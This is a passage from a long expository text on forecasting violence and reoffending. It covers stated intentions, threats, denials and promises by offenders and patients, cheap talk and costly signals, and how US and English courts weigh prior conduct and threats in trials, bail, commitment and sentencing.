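In the 2023 analysis, intention had a weight of 0.46 for alcohol, higher than for diet, exercise, travel or behaviour that protects health. Intentions can therefore predict acts that people may regret as well as acts they are proud of. But most drinkers can tell a researcher their plans without risking arrest, while people who intend to commit a serious offence have a reason to lie. Those who lie make stated intentions a weaker predictor of offending than real intentions.

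Criminologists often get around this reluctance by describing a hypothetical situation, such as having a car outside after an evening of drinking, and asking people how likely they would be to break the law. This gets answers from people who would never volunteer a threat, and the scenario can specify the action and the context. But someone who answers calmly at a desk may misjudge what he would do when drunk, angry or among friends. To learn whether his answer predicts offending, a researcher has to follow him until he meets a real opportunity. Comparing his answer with his past offences is easier, but it shows only that his forecast agrees with his record.

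The wording of the question may also matter. Wood and colleagues distinguish asking people what they intend to do from asking what they expect to do, and cite evidence that expectations correlate more strongly with later behaviour. An intention mainly reflects what someone wants, while an expectation also reflects what is likely to get in the way. Ouellette and Wood found that past behaviour was related slightly more closely to expectations (0.45) than to intentions (0.40). People apparently consider their past behaviour when asked what they expect to do.

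The difference could be larger for violence. A clinician who asks only about plans will miss the risk from a patient who intends no harm but often loses his temper. If she instead asks him how likely he is to hit someone, he has to take his temper into account.

### How far ahead the forecast looks

In the health studies, intention predicted behaviour almost as well over longer intervals as over shorter ones, although one would expect a present state of mind to predict next week better than next year. The 2023 analysis gave intention a weight of 0.34 when researchers measured behaviour within four weeks and 0.32 when they waited longer. The weight for habit fell from 0.30 to 0.17. (The abstract has this result the wrong way round.) The 2018 analysis used the same four-week dividing line and found no significant difference over time for either intention or past behaviour.

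These comparisons are between studies, not between earlier and later behaviour in the same people, so some other difference may have hidden a decline in how well intentions predict behaviour after longer waits. In the studies that Ouellette and Wood used for their weights, the average wait was about 80 days for rare acts and 50 for frequent ones. If intentions predict rare acts better, as they argue, longer waits will tend to occur in the studies where intentions predict well.

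Intentions about health may also last longer than many threats. Someone who plans in October to get a flu vaccination has no particular reason to feel differently in November, but a patient who threatens a nurse for refusing him a cigarette may have forgotten it by dinner. In the Australian psychiatric system, most of the violence that followed threats came within a day. How long a statement stays predictive depends on how long the state of mind behind it is likely to last, which could be years for a grievance against a former business partner.

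#### Checklists for the next 24 hours

Two tools used on psychiatric wards, the Brøset Violence Checklist and the Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression, estimate the risk of violence over the next 24 hours. The Brøset checklist counts verbal threats among its warning signs. Fazel, Toynbee and colleagues (2023), in *Modifiable risk factors for inpatient violence in psychiatric hospital*, cite a systematic review that found such tools distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients better than the HCR-20 and the PCL-R, which take longer to complete and rely more on the patient's history.

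This supports giving current behaviour, including threats, more weight when the forecast covers a short period. It does not show how much of the accuracy comes from threats, since the checklists combine them with other signs. Part of the advantage may also come from detecting assaults that are already developing.

A higher AUC over 24 hours does not mean staff can be more confident about any one patient. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of being violent in the next six months, spread evenly over the period. His risk on any given day is then about 0.12%. If he were 50 times as likely to be violent on a day when he made a threat, his risk that day would still be only about 6%. That may well justify moving other patients away from him, but not locking him up for six months. A long-range tool helps with decisions about discharge and supervision, for which his state on one afternoon is nearly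 irrelevant.

Fazel, Toynbee and colleagues tried to cover the period in between. They followed 89 patients on forensic and general wards in England. Clinicians rated each patient on ten changeable factors, including anxiety, impulsivity and verbal or physical aggression, about once a week on general wards and every four weeks on forensic ones, making 624 assessments. The outcome was violence or aggression in the week or four weeks after a rating, and 93 such incidents occurred.

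A model that used only age, sex, diagnosis and type of ward had an AUC of 0.75. Adding the ten changeable factors raised it to 0.77, and none of them predicted violence on its own. Also adding an estimate of each patient's tendency to be involved in incidents raised the AUC to 0.87. That estimate came from the same incidents the model was used to predict, so it could not have helped with a new patient. But the increase suggests that lasting differences between patients mattered more than the changes staff recorded between ratings.

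The difference in timing could explain why these results seem to contradict the success of the 24-hour checklists. If a patient's anger lasts for hours, a rating made three weeks before an incident will miss it, whereas a daily checklist might not. The results could also differ because staff respond to patients who seem agitated, which prevents some of the violence, or because the incident reports included patients whether or not they had started the trouble. Only 48 of the 93 incidents involved a patient whom staff considered the instigator, and a factor that predicts attacking someone might not predict being attacked.

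### When asking changes the answer

Forecasters who ask people about their future behaviour may slightly change it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. In one study that Wood and colleagues describe, 26% of students who were asked about their intentions later reported exercising, compared with 14% of those who were not asked. The difference was still there two months after the question.

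Most effects are smaller. Across 116 published tests, Wood and colleagues found an average effect of d = 0.24. By a standard conversion, an effect of that size would raise a rate of 14% to about 20%. Even this average may be too high if researchers were less likely to publish studies that found no effect.

Nobody has a good explanation for the effect. A question might bring people's attitudes to mind, make them uncomfortable about past failures, or lead them to imagine the act so that it is easier to do later. Wood and colleagues tested these ideas against the 116 results and found little support for any of them.

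Wood and colleagues found that the effect of asking was larger for easy acts and socially desirable ones, and smaller for risky behaviour. A clinician who asks a patient about violence therefore has little reason to fear that the question will cause it. The question might even make violence less likely, since they cite studies in which asking about an act reduced it among people who disapproved of it. But the tests mostly concerned health, shopping and good causes, so they are weak evidence about the effect of asking an angry man whether he is going to hurt his wife.

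Every self-forecast comes from someone who was asked for one, so its accuracy should be judged from studies of people who were also asked. The effect introduces error when a forecaster applies a base rate from people nobody questioned to people he has just interviewed. At d = 0.24, that error would be small compared with the effect of events between the forecast and the outcome, such as treatment for a patient or further training for a language model.

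## What denials, remorse and promises reveal about future conduct

Campus police released Prosenjit Poddar after he promised to stay away from Tatiana Tarasoff, so he stood to gain from the promise whether or not he meant it. People who distrust such reassurances can argue from what the speaker gains by being believed, without assuming that offenders are unusually dishonest.

By Bayes' rule, a statement should change a forecast only if people who will do harm make it more or less often than people who won't. A prisoner who promises a parole board that he won't hurt anyone is more likely to go free if the board believes him, whether or not he will be violent. He gives up nothing by promising, and the board can't check the promise until he is out. Nearly every prisoner therefore makes it, so the board learns almost nothing from hearing it.

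An admission against interest is an exception to this argument. A prisoner who says he will probably get into fights again hurts his chances of release, so few would say it unless they believed it.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) models such statements. A speaker who knows something the listener doesn't sends a message, and the listener then makes a decision that affects them both. How much the message can convey depends on how closely the two agree about what the listener should do. If their interests are far enough apart, the listener does best to ignore the message.

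A statement can be informative even when the speaker faces no direct penalty for lying. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin explain in *Cheap Talk* (1996) that such a statement is credible when the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true. A patient who fears his own temper and wants the staff to stop him is in this position, as is a teenager who leaks a plan because he hopes someone will intervene.

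A costly signal is an act that people who will do harm find harder than people who won't. Suppose that release is worth B to any prisoner, and that a year of weekly alcohol tests costs a peaceful man c₁ and a violent man, who finds it harder to stop drinking, c₂. Passing the tests separates the two men only if

c₁ < B < c₂

If release is worth more than c₂, both men will stay sober for the year, and the board again learns nothing. So an act can be difficult and unpleasant without being a useful signal.

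In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 prisoners will be violent within two years of release, so a forecaster starts from a risk of 20% for each one.

| What the prisoner says or does | Of the 200 who will be violent | Of the 800 who will not | Risk after learning this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises the parole board that he won't hurt anyone | 188 | 792 | 19% |
| Tells the board that he probably will | 12 | 8 | 60% |
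| Says in a confidential interview that he won't | 100 | 720 | 12% |
| Says in the interview that he probably will | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| Passes a year of alcohol tests | 60 | 480 | 11% |
| Fails or refuses the tests | 140 | 320 | 30% |

The promise to the board lowers the estimated risk by less than one percentage point. The admission triples it, but only 12 of the 200 violent men make one, so a board that acted only on admissions would miss the other 188. The same promise is much more informative in the confidential interview, where nobody gains by lying.

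Admissions can be unreliable too. A patient with nowhere to sleep may exaggerate his violent thoughts to stay in hospital, so the forecaster has to consider what each speaker wants.

### Denial among sexual offenders

Much of the research on reassurances concerns sexual offenders who deny the crime they were convicted of. Assessors have often read this denial as a sign of future risk. Public Safety Canada's *Is Denial Always A Problem For Sexual Offenders?* (2008) notes that most treatment programmes refuse people who deny their offences.

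*The Characteristics of Persistent Sexual Offenders* (Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, 2005) combined 82 studies that followed a total of 29,450 offenders for an average of five to six years. About 14% committed another recorded sexual offence. In the nine studies that measured denial, offenders who reoffended sexually had denied their crimes about as often as those who did not (d = 0.02, equivalent to an AUC of 0.51). The margin of error for d runs from −0.15 to 0.19, so a small effect in either direction is possible. Low motivation for treatment was no better a predictor (d = −0.08).

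Reoffending of any kind, however, had a small link (d = 0.12), unlikely to be due to chance, with a category combining denial, minimisation (playing down the crime), lack of empathy, low motivation and poor progress in treatment. Its link with antisocial traits and a history of breaking rules was more than four times as strong (d = 0.52).

A guilty man has an obvious reason to deny his crime before he is convicted, but afterwards he has more to gain by admitting it. Courts are lenient towards people who show remorse, and a prisoner who keeps denying his crime may lose his place in treatment and look more dangerous to an assessor. These results therefore support the argument about incentives less than they first seem to. A prisoner may deny his crime from shame, or because his wife would leave him if he confessed, and neither reason has much to do with whether he will offend again. Hanson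 and Morton-Bourgon add that offenders who minimise their crimes are at least acknowledging that such crimes are wrong.

Release decisions could also have hidden a real effect. If boards release men who deny their crimes only when everything else about them looks safe, the deniers in a study of released men will be an unusually safe group.

#### Offenders for whom denial may matter

*Is Denial Always A Problem For Sexual Offenders?* summarises research on three samples, with 489, 490 and 73 men, followed for an average of five to eight years. Denial again had no overall link with sexual reoffending, but the pattern differed by risk level. Low-risk men who denied their crimes reoffended more than those who admitted them, while high-risk men who denied theirs reoffended less. The difference was clearest among men who had offended only against relatives. About 15% of those who denied their crimes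 reoffended, compared with 5% of those who admitted them.

*Denial Predicts Recidivism for Some Sexual Offenders*, the paper behind the summary, reports that the effect among low-risk men was contrary to the researchers' expectations, and that they traced it to particular items on the risk scale only afterwards. Patterns found by searching through subgroups often disappear in new data, but Public Safety Canada reports the same results in all three samples, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

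One possible explanation is that a father who persuades his wife he is innocent may be able to go home to the child he abused. His denial would raise the risk of further abuse by giving him an opportunity, even if it was not evidence of his intentions.

*Denial and Minimization Among Sexual Offenders* (Langton, Barbaree and colleagues, 2008) examined how men presented themselves after treatment and found that whether a man denied or minimised his crime did not predict reoffending. Among 102 men who had no further treatment, a finer measure of minimisation did help to predict it, but only in combination with actuarial risk. This is another subgroup result, and the subgroup was small. A forecaster has some reason to take denial seriously in an incest offender, but little reason to hold it against a rapist whose record already puts him at high risk.

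#### What the same offenders admitted

The sexual offenders' admissions were more informative than their denials. In five of the studies that Hanson and Morton-Bourgon reviewed, covering 780 men, researchers asked about deviant sexual interests, such as attraction to children. Men who reported such interests were more likely to reoffend sexually (d = 0.38). The association was weaker for physiological tests of arousal (d = 0.24) and for attempts to infer the same interests from a man's past offences (d = 0.15).

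The margins of error overlap, so this does not prove that asking men about their interests works better than testing them or reading their files. But it fits the claim about admissions against interest, because few men would falsely tell a researcher that they are attracted to children. The answers still predict only modestly (d = 0.38, or an AUC of about 0.61), and some men with such interests presumably denied having them.

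### Remorse and claims of change

In five studies of 1,745 sexual offenders, lack of empathy for the victim did not predict sexual reoffending (d = −0.08), though one might expect it to. Empathy is not quite the same as remorse, but assessors judge both largely from what the offender says and how he says it, often when he knows that his release depends on their opinion.

Hanson and Morton-Bourgon suggest that assessors may be unable to recognise sincere remorse in these settings. Suppose, for example, that half of a group of offenders are sincerely remorseful, and that 10% of that half will reoffend, compared with 20% of the rest. An assessor who always recognised sincere remorse would find that it halves the risk. An assessor who is right 60% of the time would find that 14% of the people he considers remorseful reoffend, compared with 16% of the others. A study would need thousands of offenders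 to detect a gap that small.

The evidence therefore shows that remorse, as assessors currently judge it, is of little use in predicting sexual offences. It cannot show that remorse itself makes no difference, but forecasters have to work with judged remorse because they never observe the remorse itself.

Claims to have changed during treatment raise the same difficulty. In seven studies, poor progress in treatment had a weak link with sexual reoffending (d = 0.14) that could be due to chance. The link was much stronger in two programmes that judged progress in a highly structured way (d = 0.50 and 0.55). Better assessment may capture some of the information that general impressions miss, but Hanson and Morton-Bourgon selected these two successes from a larger number of attempts.

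Palo Alto University's *Self-Reported anti-social attitudes may not be a valid indicator of risk* describes a study of offenders who filled in questionnaires about their criminal attitudes before and after treatment. Several scores predicted reoffending at both times, and on average the offenders' attitudes improved a good deal. But how much an individual improved did not predict whether he reoffended, which is a reason for caution in relying on a prisoner's account of his own progress. Some offenders may have learned which answers the staff wanted. Or the change may have been real but hard to measure, since the difference between two imprecise scores is less precise than either score.

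Persuading someone to admit an offence may not make him less dangerous. *Participants' Experiences of Sex Offender Treatment* finds no evidence that overcoming denial would reduce reoffending, and warns that therapists who confront people about their denial can drive them out of treatment.

### Prisoners who expect to stay out of crime

Prisoners' forecasts of their own future resemble promises more than denials do. In *Prisoners' positive illusions of their post-release success*, Dhami, Mandel and colleagues (2006) compared the forecasts of American and British prisoners with official statistics and found that the prisoners were too optimistic.

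*Early attempts at desistance from crime* describes an English study by Joanna Shapland and Anthony Bottoms that followed 113 prisoners aged 19 to 22. 56% said they had decided to give up crime, and another 37% wanted to but did not know if they could. Within three years, 90 of the 113 had a new conviction. Even if the other 23 had all decided to stop, at least about 40 of the roughly 63 who had made that decision were convicted again.

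Many of the young men probably meant what they said and then went back to the same friends and the same lack of money. Prisoners overrate themselves even when they have little to gain by it. The psychologist Sarah Taylor, who has studied their tendency to consider themselves better than the average prisoner, found that they also expected to improve. A failed forecast misleads a parole board just as much whether it came from dishonesty or wishful thinking. The remedies differ, because confidentiality can make people more honest without giving them a better idea of what they will do.

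Prisoners' forecasts of their own conduct can be too hopeful on average and still show which prisoners are more dangerous. *Early attempts at desistance from crime* tested this on 24 Dutch men who had served 30 to 50 months for serious non-sexual offences. Shortly before each man's release, an interviewer asked whether he thought he would commit crimes in future, and promised not to share the answer with prison staff or other officials. About three months after release, the interviewer asked him what he had been doing.

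| Forecast before release | No crime in three months | Crime in three months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out of crime | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Would commit crimes | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Unclear | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Eight of the 24 men told the interviewer that they expected to go on committing crimes, and 75% of them did, compared with 18% of those who expected not to. Chance alone would produce so strong a link only about one time in 40. Hardly anyone would admit to a parole board that they expected to reoffend, and without those eight admissions the interviewer would have learned very little from the forecasts.

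The study is very small, and the men themselves reported nearly all of the outcomes, so a man who hid his plans in prison could also have hidden his crimes afterwards. The follow-up lasted only three months, and all but one of the men were still under supervision. About half of Dutch prisoners with sentences of this length eventually reoffend, so some of the nine successes may not have lasted.

*The 'chicken and egg' of subjective and social factors in desistance* gives some support to the idea that a prisoner's outlook matters. It followed 130 male property offenders for ten years and concluded that their state of mind before release directly affected what happened later.

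Confidence can also be a bad sign. In *Predicting reconviction using the Psychological Inventory*, Palmer and Hollin (2004) gave prisoners a questionnaire with eight scales of criminal thinking. Prisoners who were later reconvicted differed from the others on only one scale, scoring higher on "superoptimism", roughly the belief that one can get away with things. This scale had incremental validity, improving the prediction even after Palmer and Hollin accounted for age and number of previous convictions, although the prisoners answering it were not stating an intention to offend. A man who is sure he will stay out of prison may mean that he will give up crime, or that he won't get caught next time.

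### Whether prisoners lie when release depends on it

If incentives matter as much as the argument claims, prisoners should describe themselves more favourably when their release is at stake. Loza, Loza Fanous and Heseltine (2007) tested this in *The myth of offenders' deception on self-report measure predicting recidivism*, using the Self-Appraisal Questionnaire, which predicts reoffending from offenders' own answers. They compared 429 offenders who completed it for research with 75 who completed it as part of an assessment for early release. In a second study, 106 people completed it twice, once after hearing that their answers were for research and once after hearing that their answers would affect decisions about their release.

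Neither study found that people distorted their answers to win release. According to the summary in *The Utility of Patients' Self-Perceptions of Violence Risk*, prisoners admitted to about as much past crime under either condition. Correctional Service of Canada's *Do offenders lie* (2014) reviews this and related research on men in federal prisons, including *Predictive validity despite social desirability* (Mills, Loza and Kroner, 2003), which tested 124 men during assessments for release. In that study, self-report scales predicted about equally well for men who tended to present themselves in a good light and for men who did not.

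These findings are good evidence against the view that prisoners say whatever suits them, but they are weaker evidence about promises. A prisoner's past crimes are largely in his file, so he knows that an assessor can catch him lying about his convictions and that he would gain little by it. The assessor has no such record to check when the prisoner says what he will do next year.

The designs also leave room for doubt. The 75 candidates for early release were different people from the 429 volunteers, and if they had worse histories, some concealment could have lowered their scores to the volunteers' level. The second study avoids this problem by testing the same people twice, but they may have remembered their earlier answers or doubted that a research questionnaire would affect their release.

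The Correctional Service of Canada also reports that the more antisocial a man was, the less he tried to make a good impression. This could mean that men who see nothing wrong with fighting don't bother to hide it. But scales that detect favourable self-presentation usually count claims of unusually good behaviour, so a man who really does behave well will make more of these claims and look less honest than he is.

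Researchers could directly test whether prisoners predict their own violence less accurately when the answer affects their release. They would ask every prisoner for a prediction, count it towards release for a randomly chosen half, and then follow everyone. This would be hard to justify, because some prisoners would stay locked up longer for answering candidly. The research in which patients rated their own risk of violence left the same question open.

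### Threats made for gain

Threats, like promises, can be weak evidence of what the speaker will do, because someone who is bluffing gains as much from being believed as someone who isn't. A robber who says "give me the money or I'll shoot" wants his victim to believe him, whether or not he is willing to fire. A man who threatens his former business partner may want to be paid what he is owed, or just to see the partner frightened. Making a threat carries some risk, since the target may call the police, but a speaker who expects the target to keep quiet can ignore that risk.

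Leakage, such as telling a brother or a friend about the plan, puts no pressure on the target unless the speaker expects it to be passed on. On this argument, leakage should be more informative than a direct threat, as it was in Almond and colleagues' online survey. If 5% of people who make threats were later violent, the survey's figures imply that a direct threat would raise the estimated chance of violence to less than 6%, while leakage would raise it to about 19%. The survey-based figure for leakage is probably too high.

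However, people who use threats to get something can still be dangerous. Blackmailers in England and Wales, who by definition make threats for gain, were about as likely to be convicted of homicide later as people convicted of threats to kill. A blackmailer may be bluffing about what he will do, but making the threat is itself conduct, and it is evidence of what he is like.

Conditional threats are also hard to score afterwards. If the business partner pays and nobody gets hurt, a researcher will count the threat as a false alarm, even though the man may have been ready to carry it out. The officer should therefore find out whether the threat came with a demand and what the man is likely to do if the partner refuses.

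## How courts weigh words and deeds when they forecast danger

A forecaster can use any information that makes a prediction more accurate, but a court also has to decide whether it is fair to use that information against someone. People who agree about how well prior conduct predicts future conduct may disagree about whether using it is fair. An officer deciding whom to watch can read the file of a man with four assault convictions. But if prosecutors later charge that man with beating someone outside a pub, an American jury will probably never hear about the convictions.

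The rules depend on what the court has to decide. At a trial, the court decides whether someone did a particular thing in the past, and the rules limit how it can use prior conduct. Most of those limits no longer apply when the court forecasts what someone will do, as it does when it refuses bail, commits a patient to hospital or takes away a gun.

### Proving what someone did

The leading American case on stated intentions was an insurance dispute. Three companies had insured John Hillmon's life for a total of $25,000. His widow claimed that a gun had gone off by accident and killed him in March 1879 in a camp at Crooked Creek, Kansas. The insurers claimed that he was in hiding and that the body was that of Frederick Adolph Walters. Walters's sister and fiancée had last heard from him at the start of that month, when he wrote to them from Wichita that he was about to leave with a man called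 Hillmon. He told his fiancée that Hillmon was going to start a sheep ranch and had promised him good wages.

The trial judge excluded Walters's letters as hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. In *Mutual Life Insurance Company v. Hillmon* (1892), the US Supreme Court set aside the verdicts for Hillmon's widow and held that the letters were proper evidence. They showed that Walters intended to leave Wichita with Hillmon, which made it more probable that he had, though it did not prove that he had left.

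The Court reasoned that other people can learn a man's intentions only from his words and behaviour, and that once he is dead there is hardly any other evidence of them. It also stressed that Walters wrote in circumstances "precluding a suspicion of misrepresentation". He had nothing to gain by misleading his fiancée about his travel plans, so his letters did not raise the doubts that a prisoner's promise to a parole board does. The Court quoted the English judge Sir George Jessel, who thought the strength of such evidence depended heavily on how soon the act was due to follow the statement.

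In *Particular Intentions*, Marianne Wesson credits the decision with inventing an exception to the hearsay rule. The exception, now part of Rule 803, *Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, admits a statement of the speaker's state of mind at the time, such as a motive, intent or plan, but not a statement of memory offered to prove what the speaker remembers. Under this exception, a court can admit "I'm going to Denver on Friday" to help prove that the speaker went, but not "I went to Denver on Friday." The committee that drafted the rules explained, in a note printed in the U.S. Code (2013), that admitting such statements of memory would virtually destroy the hearsay rule, since almost any account of the past is also evidence of what the speaker believes.

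Prosecutors can get a defendant's threat before a jury more easily than the defendant can get in his own promise to stay away from the victim. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a person's own statement is not hearsay when the other side offers it against him. The drafters required no guarantee that such statements are trustworthy, and justified admitting them by the nature of an adversarial trial. The defendant can't use this rule for his promise because he would be offering it in his own favour, so he has to rely on the hearsay exception for states of mind.

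That exception matters most for statements by people other than the defendant. UNC School of Government's *Mental/Physical Condition* (2023), a guide for North Carolina courts, gives a victim's fear of the defendant as a common example. If a victim told her sister that she was going to meet the defendant that night, the remark can help prove that she went. It is more doubtful whether the remark can also help prove that he was there. When Congress adopted the rules, the House Judiciary Committee wanted such statements used to prove only what the speaker did, although Walters's letters had also been used to show what Hillmon did.

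#### Why juries seldom hear about earlier crimes

Courts apply a stricter rule to prior conduct. Under Rule 404(b), a prosecutor may not offer evidence of another crime or wrong to show that the defendant has a certain character and acted on it in the present case. The drafters' notes, printed in the U.S. Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence, Article IV. Relevance and Its Limits* (2023), quote a California commission that considered character evidence "of slight probative value" and potentially very prejudicial. The commission feared that jurors would reward the good man and punish the bad one, whatever the evidence showed had happened. The drafters conceded that the pattern of the rules owed more to history and experience than to logic.

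Prior conduct can be a good predictor of who will commit assaults but weak evidence of who committed a particular one. Suppose a stranger attacks someone in a town of 10,000 men, 100 of whom have a conviction for assault, and each of those 100 is 30 times as likely to be the attacker as a man without one. The chance that the attacker is among the 100 is about 23%, but the chance that he is any particular one of them is only 0.23%. If the police arrested a man because of his record, a jury that also treats the record as confirmation of his guilt is counting it twice.

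The record can still be powerful when combined with other evidence. If the other evidence fits two men equally well and only one has a conviction, the odds are 30 to 1 that he is the attacker. This is the best argument against the rule. Its defenders can reply that jurors cannot know whether the right multiple is 30 or 3, and that some will convict on thin evidence because they think a man with that history belongs in prison anyway.

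A stated intention avoids several of these problems. Walters named his companion, the place he was leaving and roughly when he would go, so his letters closely matched the act the insurers wanted to prove. Four convictions help an officer choose whom to watch for the next two years because they show how often a man hits people, but they reveal little about one particular night. Jurors also had no reason to dislike Walters for planning a trip to Colorado. A threat to kill is more likely to turn them against a defendant, and under Rule 403 the judge may exclude any evidence whose value is substantially outweighed by the danger of unfair prejudice.

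Rule 404(b) lets prosecutors use a defendant's other acts for purposes other than proving character, such as proving motive, intent, preparation, plan or identity. To illustrate relevance, the drafters mention a defendant who bought a revolver shortly before a fatal shooting. If the man who threatened his former business partner were on trial for shooting him, the jury could hear about the threat, the new gun and the phone calls to the partner's office. It would probably not hear about a fight he had ten years earlier. Threat assessors would choose similar evidence.

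The rule is less strict in practice than it appears. American courts use it to admit evidence of other crimes every day, according to *Character Assassination*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*. Some critics complain that judges treat the permitted purposes as exceptions to the ban, so jurors draw the inference about character that the rule forbids. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules noted in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2019) that several appeals courts had called for more care. Since December 2020, prosecutors have had to explain the purpose of the evidence and the reasoning that supports it before trial, normally in writing.

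Congress has also made a large exception for sexual crimes. Under Rules 413 to 415, a court may admit evidence that someone accused of sexual assault or child molestation has committed such crimes before, and the jury may consider it on any relevant matter. The Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, recommended different rules, but Congress's version took effect in July 1995. The American Psychiatric Association notes that sexual offenders specialise more than most criminals, which gives the exception some support. It adds that risk assessments are no more accurate for them than for other offenders.

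English courts admit evidence of earlier crimes far more widely than American courts do. Under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, prosecutors may offer evidence of a defendant's bad character if it is relevant to an important issue in the case, which can include whether the defendant tends to commit the kind of offence charged. The judge must exclude the evidence if it would make the trial too unfair. In *R v Hanson* (2005), the Court of Appeal warned prosecutors not to use a defendant's record to prop up a weak case, and noted that a single earlier conviction will often show no tendency. Four convictions for assaults in pubs might well be enough to show one. Researchers seldom know for certain who was guilty, so it is hard to tell whether the English or the American approach leads to fewer wrong verdicts.

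### When words are enough for a conviction

Someone who decides to commit a murder and tells a friend has not attempted murder. Under the Model Penal Code, a draft criminal code that many American states have followed, an attempt also requires a substantial step that strongly corroborates the criminal purpose. Lying in wait for the victim or scouting the planned crime scene can be such a step. This requirement reduces the risk that a court will punish an empty boast, and it gives people time to change their minds before they are guilty of an attempt.

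In England, a conviction for attempt requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory" under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981. In *R v Campbell* (1991), police arrested a man about a yard from the door of a post office, carrying an imitation gun and a threatening note. He admitted that he had planned to rob it but said he had since given up the plan. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery because he had not gone inside. His conduct would have alarmed any threat assessor, but the court had to decide whether he had already committed the crime.

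A threat can be a crime even if the person who makes it takes no step towards carrying it out. The US Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) concerned a man who sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. He opened another account whenever she blocked him. Some messages were mundane, some suggested that he was watching her, and some were hostile, including one that told her to die. She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. Prosecutors' only evidence that he had followed her was his own claims, so they based their case entirely on the messages.

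The U.S. Supreme Court defined true threats, which the First Amendment does not protect, as serious expressions that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. Whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it, and the harm includes the fear it causes. A person can therefore be guilty of making a threat without ever intending to hurt anyone, and the court does not have to predict whether they will be violent.

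Colorado's courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must also prove that the speaker was at least reckless. UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* explains that a reckless speaker knows others could regard his statements as threatening violence and makes them anyway. The majority worried that fear of prosecution for a misunderstood remark might keep people who make no threats from speaking. It acknowledged that the requirement would make some dangerous threats harder to prosecute.

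A conviction under this standard shows that the speaker was willing to risk frightening someone, but not that he had a plan. The high rate of later violence among people convicted of threats to kill in Victoria, Australia, is a reason for concern about such offenders, but a court can convict someone of making a threat without finding that they are likely to be violent.

### Decisions about what someone will do

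A judge or clinician who has to prevent future harm faces a different question. The table lists some of the main decisions and the kinds of evidence relevant to them.

| Decision | What the decision-maker has to find | What the law directs attention to |
|---|---|---|
| Bail in US federal courts | No condition of release would reasonably protect other people | The charge, the strength of the evidence, character, past conduct and criminal record |
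| Extended sentence in England | A significant risk of serious harm to the public from further offences of listed kinds | The present offence, with other offences and patterns of behaviour |
| Ordinary civil commitment in the US | Mental illness and danger to the patient or others | Often a recent act or signs of imminent danger, including what the patient says |
| Commitment of sexual offenders in Kansas | A mental abnormality or personality disorder that makes further sexual violence likely | A past charge or conviction, diagnosis and expert opinion |
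| Death sentence in Texas | A probability of violent crimes that would make the defendant a continuing threat | The murder, the defendant's record and character, and expert opinion |
| Firearm removal in Connecticut | A risk of imminent injury to the person or to others | Recent threats or violence, then longer-term history |
| Therapist's duty to protect in California | A serious threat of violence against an identifiable victim | What the patient has communicated |

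The Bail Reform Act of 1984 requires judges to consider a defendant's record, and the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply at the bail hearing. A judge may therefore jail a defendant before trial partly because of convictions that the trial jury will never learn about, but only with clear and convincing evidence that the defendant is dangerous. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the Act, reasoning that detention to protect the public is regulation, not punishment.

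England once gave prior conduct even more weight. The test of dangerousness in the Criminal Justice Act 2003 originally required judges to assume that an adult with an earlier conviction for a listed offence was dangerous, unless that assumption would be unreasonable. Parliament removed the assumption in 2008. Judges still consider an offender's record under the current test, in the Sentencing Act 2020, but they decide for themselves how much risk it shows.

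According to the American Psychiatric Association, US states began in the 1960s to require that patients be dangerous, not merely in need of treatment, before they could be civilly committed. *Risky Business* (2011), an article about clinicians who assess risk, notes that most statutes require an overt act or evidence of imminent danger, and that a patient can meet the requirement by voicing thoughts of suicide or homicide. Telling a nurse about a plan to kill someone can therefore be enough for commitment, even though it is not attempted murder.

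The dangerousness standard also gave clinicians an incentive to find danger in patients who needed help, because being judged dangerous had become the usual way to get a hospital bed. Pressure to shorten hospital stays then encouraged the staff responsible for discharge to accept more risk. According to the association, these opposing pressures probably made it harder to apply a consistent standard. For example, clinicians might treat a statement as a sign of danger when a patient asks for a bed, but accept the same statement when the hospital needs the bed for someone else.

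*Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997) concerned Leroy Hendricks, who had a long record of molesting children and testified that he could not control the urge when he was under stress. He said the only sure way to stop himself was to die. The Supreme Court allowed Kansas to keep him confined after his prison sentence because a mental abnormality made him dangerous in a way he could not control. Such a forecast is credible because it is an admission against interest, and Kansas used this one to justify confining him indefinitely.

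Danger alone is not normally enough for this kind of confinement. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the Court ruled that the state could not keep a man in a psychiatric hospital just for being dangerous once he was no longer mentally ill. A violent man without a mental disorder usually goes free at the end of his sentence, even if a forecaster considers him as dangerous as Hendricks.

A Texas jury must find that a defendant would probably commit violent crimes in the future before it can sentence him to death. At the trial of Thomas Barefoot, who had murdered a police officer, two psychiatrists who had never examined him predicted that he would be violent again. One of them, James Grigson, put the chance at 100%. The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that psychiatrists were wrong in about two out of three predictions of long-term violence and should not testify about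 it.

In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the US Supreme Court allowed psychiatrists to testify that a defendant would be violent in the future. The majority thought that cross-examination and opposing experts would let jurors discount bad predictions. Justice Harry Blackmun pointed out in dissent that no reputable expert could confidently predict that a defendant would *not* be violent. The defence therefore can't answer a confident prediction with an equally confident one, and an honest expert may sound evasive beside someone who claims to be certain.

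Even if the association's figure is right, the predictions may have had some value. If one in ten people in a population turned violent, but one in three of those whom psychiatrists called dangerous did, a prediction of danger would more than triple a person's estimated risk. That increase might justify closer supervision, but hardly an execution or a claim that violence was 100% certain.

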